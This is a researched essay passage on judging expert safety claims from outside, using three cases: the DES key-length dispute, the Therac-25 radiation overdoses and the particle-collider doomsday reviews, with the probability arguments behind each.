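Hellman told the September workshop he had information that NSA had set the key size. Tuchman replied that IBM alone was responsible for the cipher and that there had been no collusion.

Hellman was closer to the truth. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported, in its *Unclassified Summary* of a classified investigation, that NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but that IBM made the decisions and NSA did not tamper with the design. According to NSA's internal history, since declassified, NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, the length that the workshop called unacceptable, and they compromised on 56.

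According to the same history, some NSA staff did not want to help NBS. Once NSA decided to help, it discussed how to limit the damage to its own code-breaking. A single standard appealed to the agency partly because it might drive out other ciphers that NSA would otherwise have to worry about. NSA also gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with it on the cipher. The critics were right to suspect that NSA was closely involved, though its involvement doesn't prove sinister collusion.

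A cipher with strong S-boxes and a short key suited NSA. It would keep out anyone who couldn't afford to try every key, and NSA was better able than almost anyone to pay for that search.

### The machine that settled it

*Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and four colleagues (1996) warned that brute-force attacks on ciphers long considered adequate had become fast and cheap, and recommended keys of at least 75 bits. In 1997 volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet won a public contest by finding a DES key in five months. Early in 1998 another group found another key in 39 days.

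American officials still maintained that cracking a single DES message would take months and a multimillion-dollar network of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to prove them wrong. It cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found a key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys per second. At that rate, trying every key would take

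7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (8.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 819,000 seconds, or about nine and a half days

EFF was fairly lucky, because the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would take just under five days.

Diffie and Hellman were right that such a machine was practical, but too optimistic about the price. In the 1970s they expected its cost to fall from $20 million to $200,000 in ten years. EFF spent about $200,000 21 years later, on a machine that was eleven times slower. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of EFF's money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus, which later bought the firm that designed the machine. Still, the officials who doubted the $20 million figure were partly right.

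They could also say that DES had lasted as long as they promised. Most of the scientists the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence consulted had thought it more than adequate for five to ten years, and nobody is known to have built a key-search machine in that time. EFF called its machine the first unclassified one, so NSA may have had a classified one earlier. But people kept using DES long after those ten years, and anyone who had recorded encrypted messages could now read them.

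### Could an outsider have told the difference in 1977?

The insiders had investigated both objections. They had answered the one about the S-boxes, but they knew the weakness in the key was real and accepted it. The two replies sounded much the same to outsiders, because both times experts said they had looked into the matter and DES was secure enough.

NSA's refusal to explain the S-boxes was weak evidence about their safety, because the agency would have wanted silence whether the tables contained a trap door or a defence against an unpublished attack. Readers of AI companies' redacted risk reports face the same difficulty.

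The key was different because the objection to its length did not depend on anything secret. Anyone could calculate the number of possible keys and look up the speed and price of chips. The insiders' own estimates implied that a rich government could probably search all the keys within a few years. A careful outsider could have concluded in 1977 that the key was too short to keep out such an opponent, whatever NSA's motives were.

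Outsiders could only judge how likely it was that the S-boxes hid a trap door. Lexar had found odd patterns but no weakness, and NSA had confirmed that some of the patterns were deliberate and seemed to scramble messages more thoroughly. IBM had also claimed that 17 man-years of attacks had turned up no short cut, and it would have been badly embarrassed if someone had published one. But Lexar might well have missed a trap door built by the world's best code-breakers. The evidence favoured IBM without settling the matter. Hellman took a similar view at the workshop, where he was prepared to agree that DES was probably the best standard available but wanted the classified material released.

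Congress offered another way to find out, because its investigators could see secrets that the critics could not. The Senate summary of April 1978 separated the two issues, clearing NSA of tampering with the design and confirming that NSA had argued for a shorter key. But it gave none of the technical evidence, and academics remained suspicious.

Diffie recalls separating the two questions even earlier. In 1974 he reasoned that NSA would not want a strong national standard, but would get "a terrible black eye" if someone caught it endorsing a weak one. A short key fitted both motives, since it was in plain sight and nobody could call it a trick. Diffie writes that when he saw the design in 1975, he thought the basic system might be all right but had too few keys. That was a good judgement, though he described it in 1998, when he knew how both questions had turned out. At the 1976 workshop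 he was still asking how a federal standard could rest on classified design principles.

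## The Therac-25 radiation machine (1985–1987)

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state company, answered its critics freely, unlike IBM, which had a good answer to the suspicions about its S-boxes but kept it secret. When hospitals asked whether AECL's Therac-25 radiation machine could have burned their patients, the company told them this was impossible. But it had never properly examined the machine's software, which was causing some of the burns and probably most of them.

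The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. There was no official inquiry, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner were not entirely neutral, since Leveson, a computer scientist, had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with hospital physicists, quotes a statement from AECL, the manufacturer, complaining that the investigation was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for reacting quickly. AECL declined to tell Rose which details were wrong.

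### What the software replaced

The Therac-25 destroyed tumours with a beam of fast electrons. For shallow tumours, it fired the electrons at the patient, using magnets to sweep the beam over a wider area. For deeper ones, it fired them at a target that gave off X-rays, which then passed through a filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that this mode needed about 100 times the electron current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for aiming, in which the beam was never supposed to come on. The main danger of such a machine, which was well known, was that the patient would receive an enormous dose if the X-ray current came on when the target and filter were not in place.

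AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. For both, the partners added a computer to an older machine for convenience and kept the machine's interlocks, devices that stop the beam from coming on when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and relied on software for many of these checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from the earlier models. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada.

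The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not test the Therac-25 before it went on sale. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market.

### The first three reports

On 3 June 1985, Katie Yarborough was having treatment in Marietta, Georgia, after breast cancer surgery when she felt a red-hot sensation. She told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. About two weeks after the treatment, Still saw a matching mark on Yarborough's back, as though a beam had passed through her. He later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal treatment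 is about 200 rads, and 1,000 can kill if it reaches the whole body.

Still told Rose that AECL phoned him after he raised the problem with colleagues and a professional organisation, and warned him that talking about it was libel unless he had proof. Yarborough lost the use of her arm and sued that autumn. AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the injury to it before March 1986, though Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

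On 26 July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", as operators normally did when the machine paused, and the same thing happened. The operator pressed it four times in all. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

This time AECL investigated. It could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the three small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. In August it told users to check the turntable by eye, but its letter to the American hospitals did not mention that anyone had been hurt. It improved the switch system, and in September it told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not be sure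 what had caused the accident.

A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. The bureau also wanted dose faults to shut the machine down fully, so that operators could not simply press P. AECL did not install the device and only reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. These outsiders did not know what had caused the overdose either, but an independent check would detect a misplaced turntable whatever the cause.

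In December a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital considered several explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. The staff wrote to AECL in January 1986. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL replied that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital had already received the September letter about the improvement in safety, and its physicist later wrote that the letter was why the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault. They recorded the cause as unknown.

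### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986 Ray Cox, an oilfield worker, came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for electron treatment on his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The hospital's only explanation of the code was a sheet on the machine that called it a "dose input 2" error. The display also showed only 6 of the 202 prescribed units as delivered, so she pressed P to continue the treatment.

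Cox had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Cox died five months later.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says that AECL staff told him they knew of no overexposures by the Therac-25. They suggested that Cox had received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no sign that the machine could give one. Hager also checked the machine and found nothing wrong, and the hospital began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, Verdon Kidd, and saw the same message. Kidd, who was being treated for skin cancer on his face, saw a flash and heard a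 sizzling sound. He died on 1 May.

Hager took the machine out of service immediately. The accident had happened on a Friday, and he and the operator stayed at the console after everyone else had gone home. She remembered exactly what she had done, so they kept retyping the prescription and changing "x" to "e". After hours of this, Malfunction 54 appeared. They worked out that the operator had to make the correction and return to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds to trigger it, which was easy for someone who had done it hundreds of times.

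Hager practised until he could produce the fault at will, then measured the dose. He got 804 rads, realised his instrument had reached its limit, adjusted it, and found the dose was over 4,000 rads. The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager explained that the engineer had to type quickly. AECL then produced a similar fault on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

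The fault arose because two parts of the program used the operator's entry separately. One moved the turntable, and the other set the beam's strength and adjusted a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was meant to check for corrections during this time, but a mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short waits. If the operator changed X-ray to electron after that and finished before the magnets were ready, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and nothing in the program checked that the turntable and beam matched. The display then showed a low dose because the beam was too intense for the machine's radiation detectors to measure.

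The older Therac-20 contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions were triggering the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from coming on, so the error harmed nobody. AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 without knowing that they were masking a fault in software it was reusing.

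Unlike AECL, Hager could not read the program, but he had two burned patients and an experienced operator. AECL's engineers did not type as quickly as an operator with patients waiting. Outsiders often have evidence from ordinary use before insiders do, and the same can be true of people who use a chatbot every day. This evidence was especially important with the Therac-25 because the machine couldn't detect its own overdoses, so the patients' injuries were the only real sign of a serious problem.

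### The safety analysis

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, two years before the first known accident. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a possible harm back through the events that could cause it and gives each event a probability. The box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" had a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the one labelled "Computer selects wrong mode" had 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. Anyone who saw only these boxes would reasonably conclude that AECL had considered accidents very like those in Tyler and found the risk negligible.

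But AECL based the tree on assumptions that Leveson lists in *Medical Devices*. It stated that testing had reduced programming errors and that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The two probabilities therefore seem to cover only hardware failures. They would have been the same however many mistakes the program contained, so the analysis could not have revealed the error at Tyler. AECL had a document with a box for this danger, but it had only assumed that the danger was anticipated.

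AECL gave no justification for either number, and nobody outside the company has established where they came from. If the second number was the chance of an error per treatment, eleven machines each giving 50 treatments a day would average less than one such error every thousand years, but Hager and the operator produced one in an evening.

AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL later told the FDA that it had no single test plan or report for the software.

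The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement after Hamilton had a different weakness. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have based it on the chance of a switch failing, typically about 10⁻⁵. If one failure could previously cause an accident, and the new design required two independent failures, the probability would fall to

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is 100,000 times lower. This might be a fair estimate for the switches. But for the whole machine to become 100,000 times safer, the switches must have accounted for at least 99.999 per cent of the danger to begin with. AECL had not shown that they had caused even one accident. Its tests of the suspect switch were inconclusive, and Leveson and Turner think that a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose.

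AECL used the number as evidence that the machine could not have burned the first Yakima patient, and the hospital believed this because of the number. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that in every software accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a risk calculation to convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. Because she studied accidents, she would not have come across the calculations that proved right. But her experience shows that a tiny calculated probability is poor evidence of safety if the calculation leaves out the likely cause.

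### The sixth overdose and the repair

After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL and the FDA were still working on the plan on 17 January 1987, when a patient in Yakima who should have received 86 rads received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April from complications of the overdose.

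The cause was a different software error. While the operator was setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the aiming position.

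In February, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. Most could not resume until August. Users, regulators and AECL met in Toronto in March. Rose reports that the physicists insisted on a hardware solution whatever AECL did to the software. They wanted a monitor that would measure each pulse of radiation and cut off the beam if the pulse was too strong. AECL's final plan included one, along with an independent check on the turntable like the one outsiders had recommended in 1985.

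That autumn an AECL representative and the Yakima physicist, David Judd, tried to cause another accident by firing the beam into plastic. They disconnected the other safety devices one by one, reactivated the cursor key and reloaded the old software, but the monitor still shut the machine down. This was evidence of safety because the test could have failed, and it did not require anyone to find every error in the program. AECL also commissioned a new safety analysis, completed in 1988, which assumed that any software fault might occur once in 10,000 hours. Leveson and Turner doubt that one rate could fit every kind of fault, but the earlier analysis had left software faults out.

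### How much AECL could have known

AECL's task was harder than it looks in hindsight. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there, and Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment. Few people had published safety analyses of software. The early reports were also unclear. At first, Still asked a question rather than reporting an injury. His hospital had no printout of Yarborough's treatment, and its doctors had never seen such a large overdose. The machine also stopped harmlessly so often that one clinic averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

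Hospitals also had no shared system for reporting accidents, and American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the FDA, so each hospital thought its case was unique. AECL had less excuse, because it was in the best position to connect the cases. By the time its engineers arrived in Tyler in March 1986, the company had received Still's question, the Hamilton report and the letter from Yakima, and Yarborough had sued it. Poor communication inside the company may explain some of its denials, since FDA investigators found that it had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents. But the hospitals relied on AECL to tell them about other cases, and its assurances made them less likely to suspect the machine.

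In 1990, the law began to require hospitals to report incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA. A year earlier, the head of Congress's audit office had testified that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The FDA also extended its guidelines to cover software, and by 1994 it required documentation of the software in new medical products. Leveson said the FDA's original response was impressive once people understood the accidents. In 2017, she judged that its follow-through had been weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents involving such machines than on preventing them.

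Leveson and Turner also quote a more ambitious proposal from Alan Rawlinson, a physicist at the Toronto hospital that hosted the March meeting. He pointed out in 1987 that few hospital physicists had the time or resources to assess a machine's whole safety design. He suggested that an independent panel should make that assessment before anyone used a new type of accelerator on patients.

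## Could a particle collider destroy the Earth? (1999–2008)

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked a panel of physicists whether its new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The panel concluded that it would not, and nobody has overturned that conclusion. But no one had previously studied one of the dangers in detail, and the panel had to withdraw part of its original argument.

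The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashes gold nuclei together to make a hot soup of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Scientific American described the project in March 1999 and, by its own account, was inundated with mail from worried readers. In July it printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collider might make a tiny black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and devour the planet within minutes. He had calculated that RHIC's energy was too low to make one, but he added that his calculations might be wrong.

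The magazine asked Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to write a rebuttal. According to Discover's *World Science Festival*, Wilczek later recalled learning that the letter came from a banana farmer in Hawaii, though Physics World describes Wagner as a trained nuclear physicist. Wilczek dismissed the black hole risk but mentioned a hypothetical form of matter called a strangelet, which he compared to "ice-9", a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story, and his attempt to reassure people started a new fear (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*).

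### Strangelets and the Brookhaven review

Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays almost at once. But identical quarks can't share the same state, so a large clump might have less energy with three kinds of quark than with two. If such a clump, called a strangelet, were stable and negatively charged, it would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat this until it had consumed the planet. A positively charged strangelet would gather a cloud of electrons, as a nucleus does, and remain harmless.

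Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed Wilczek and three other physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, to write a report. Park (1999) wrote in *What's New*, a newsletter on physics and politics, that Marburger had asked for a paper "explaining why it's not a worry", not really for an investigation. Brookhaven had already begun commissioning the collider in June. The panel's task therefore assumed that the collider was safe, although its calculations could still have shown otherwise.

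In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three dangers, including black holes. They estimated that gravity would be too weak by a factor of 10²² to form one, even if all the energy of a collision went into the smallest plausible space. They cited no earlier study of this danger, but the estimate takes only a few lines.

Another danger was that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision could then start a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Insiders had anticipated this in 1983, when the proposal to build RHIC prompted two astrophysicists, Piet Hut and Martin Rees, to count comparable natural collisions. They found that about 10⁴⁷ had occurred close enough for any such change to have reached us, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC.

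By contrast, the panel knew of no earlier detailed study of the catastrophe that strangelets might cause. Physicists had spent 15 years looking for strangelets, partly in collisions at Brookhaven's older accelerator and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they were hoping to discover a new kind of matter. The panel also thought that these older, lower-energy experiments were more likely than RHIC to make strangelets, which would mean that both laboratories had already run the riskier experiments without examining the risk.

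The panel argued that a disaster would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, its stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to produce a strangelet. The last was especially unlikely. Physicists compared it to making an ice cube in a furnace, because a strangelet is cold and a collision is extremely hot.

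Earlier experiments gave a rough idea of the odds. Adding another proton or neutron to a clump made it about 50 times rarer, and the panel took each strange quark to make it about five times rarer still. A typical dangerous strangelet would be as heavy as 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a nucleus of two particles, so the chance of getting from there to the strangelet is about

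(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

per collision, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned ten years. This was a generous estimate, because it assumed that every such clump would turn into a strangelet.

### The cosmic-ray argument

These arguments would fail if the theory behind them were wrong. Cosmic rays provided a check that relied less on theory. They are nuclei from space, some far more energetic than anything in an accelerator, and they have struck the Moon, which has no atmosphere to block them, for billions of years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, one should have consumed the Moon by now. The panel turned this argument into a numerical estimate in four steps.

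1. Count the collisions. Iron nuclei with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator hit iron on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years.
2. Allow for speed. Collider beams meet head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so a strangelet would fly onwards and might break up in the lunar soil. Allowing for this with a factor of a million leaves 10²² useful collisions.
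3. Work out what the Moon's survival rules out. If each of N collisions has a chance p of disaster, the Moon survives with probability of about e^(−Np). That is practically zero if Np is 10,000, but 37 per cent if Np is 1. Survival therefore suggests that p is no more than roughly 1/N, or 10⁻²².
4. Multiply by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. The chance of disaster is then at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion.

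The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only collisions at RHIC's own energy can make strangelets, the limit rises to one in 100,000. If the cosmic ray must also be as heavy as gold, natural collisions are so rare that the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), the CERN physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz assumed, more pessimistically, that collisions make only slow strangelets. Those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would then all move too fast to survive, so they looked instead at cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas until it formed stars, then destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. If a RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet with probability p, a galaxy should have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p such explosions a year.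 Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. Even if strangelets caused half of those, p could be no more than 10⁻¹⁹, which limits the risk over RHIC's lifetime to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to stop in the collider's shielding, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second, but decay long before it could become part of a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged the gap and thanked two outsiders, Wagner and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, for correspondence on the subject. Wagner had also suggested that a positively charged strangelet could grow by fusing with light atoms, and the panel showed that he was wrong. The panel conceded that under the worst assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk, but added that the assumptions needed to get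 around the limits did not make a disaster more likely.

### Kent's critique

Kent did not dispute the theoretical case for safety. He objected to the way physicists had presented the limits from cosmic rays as reassuring in themselves. With six billion people on Earth, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths

The panel's limit of one in 100,000 allows 60,000 expected deaths. These numbers are upper limits, and the real risk could well be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone must accept a risk that high, and Kent doubted that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the probability by the world's population is a standard way to compare risks, though Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd". Kent argued that most people would want to be more cautious about losing everyone at once.

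The first version of the panel's report had gone further, describing limits as weak as about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the reasoning that led such capable physicists to write this. On the assumptions behind that limit, if disaster at RHIC were certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which could hardly have survived. The Moon's survival therefore seems like overwhelming evidence of safety, but it only rules out a high probability of disaster. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

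After Kent's criticism, the panel removed these reassurances and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It also changed its main conclusion. The original conclusion, quoted in Physics Today, was that "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both" firmly excluded a catastrophe. The revised conclusion was that physical law excludes one, with evidence from cosmic rays as additional support.

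Dar and colleagues wrote in their paper that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit on the risk allowed a high probability of disaster at some point in that time. Kent told them this in January 2000, after the paper had appeared, and the paper still contains the claim.

The corrections reached other physicists more readily than the public. Kent understood that the government had partly relied on the original report when it let RHIC go ahead, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version. Kent also mistakenly doubled the panel's weakest limit, and corrected the error in 2015 after Johnson asked him about it.

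His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, suggests having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws. He also wanted people with no stake in an experiment to take part, and an acceptable level of risk to be agreed on before anyone calculated the actual risk.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN started earlier, commissioning a safety study of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) about five years before the machine was ready. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Only one of the researchers worked at CERN.

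The study was needed for strangelets. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller at the LHC, because cosmic rays of the necessary energy are much rarer. Their method would have given an upper limit on the risk of only about one in 1,000 over ten years. They had recommended either improving the limit or relying more on the theory of the collisions, and RHIC's results soon strengthened that theory. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, report that the particles produced at RHIC matched those expected from matter at 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for strangelets to form easily. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, followed the same pattern, so the panel had been reasonable to use iron on the Moon in place of gold.

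According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had meanwhile undermined Wilczek's 1999 grounds for ruling out black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at tiny distances. If such a theory were right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. But nobody had observed this Hawking radiation, and some physicists hoped to use the LHC to test the theory. Critics reasonably asked why the world's safety should depend on an unconfirmed prediction.

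The usual answer was that cosmic rays had already caused such collisions without destroying the Earth. Ellis and colleagues calculated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had hit the Earth, producing about 100,000 times as many collisions as the LHC's whole programme would. But speed was a problem here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth. The LHC might make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that physicists considered this difference in detail only after the 2003 study.

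*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) closed the gap in three stages. It first gave several reasons to expect such black holes to evaporate, including one that did not rely on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object can decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law would prevent a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

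They then supposed that black holes were stable after all. Most would start with an electric charge, because they come from charged quarks. The Earth or the Sun would stop a charged black hole, and cosmic rays have hit both for billions of years without destroying them, so charged black holes must be harmless. The process that would remove the charge relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so it would be odd for a black hole to lose its charge but never evaporate.

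Finally, they supposed that even this had happened and looked for something dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. They used white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the Sun's mass into a body about the size of the Earth, and checked the result against neutron stars, which are far denser. The danger depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. In the most extreme case, a white dwarf with the Sun's mass could not have lasted more than a few thousand years, but many are over a billion years old.

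When Giddings and Mangano were unsure how fast a black hole would grow, they assumed the fastest rate inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere had also deliberately overestimated the danger.

CERN had therefore answered the objections about strangelets and the decay of empty space before the public debate over the LHC. It also had good reason to expect that black holes would pose no danger, but it had no full answer for someone who doubted Hawking radiation. Those doubts led to a better argument, which Giddings and Mangano published in June 2008 after nine months of work. They probably began before Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii that year to stop the collider.

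Giddings and Mangano's analysis was not independent of CERN, since Mangano worked there and helped write the laboratory's 2008 safety review. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* records that five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined both the analysis and the review for CERN's governing council. The full committee, made up of scientists from outside the laboratory, endorsed the review. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) extended the analysis to a much more powerful future collider.

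The opening of CERN's reply to another objection was less informative. A researcher with a doctorate in reactor physics asked whether the beam could start a fusion chain reaction in the graphite block that absorbs it. In *Interaction of the CERN Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Beam with the Beam Dump Block*, Assmann, Ferrari and colleagues (2008) first say that CERN had reviewed all its safety analyses many times, but that alone does not show that anyone had considered fusion.

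### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some of the probabilities in this debate were extraordinarily small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. Then

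P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, there is one chance in 1,000 of disaster. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

The risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the risk would still be about one in a million even if the report had given a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰.

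One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

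In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. It treated our own survival as stronger evidence than it is. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to ask the question would be on a planet that had escaped. This especially weakens the argument about empty space, because nobody would survive to observe such a disaster once it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect using evidence about when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

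The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, since a flawed argument doesn't make the collider dangerous. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to put this number below 0.15 per cent for the LHC without a substantive argument, and they wanted further analysis before the collider started. This seems too cautious for many possible mistakes. If Giddings and Mangano had made an error about white dwarfs, for example, a disaster would still require the LHC to produce black holes that lost their charge without evaporating. A deeper mistake about gravity or quantum mechanics could be worse, because it might undermine several arguments at once.

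Ord and colleagues also explain how to reduce the second term of the formula, which is to find another argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only once in a million times. The second term then falls from one in a million to

0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. They praise Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments in this way.

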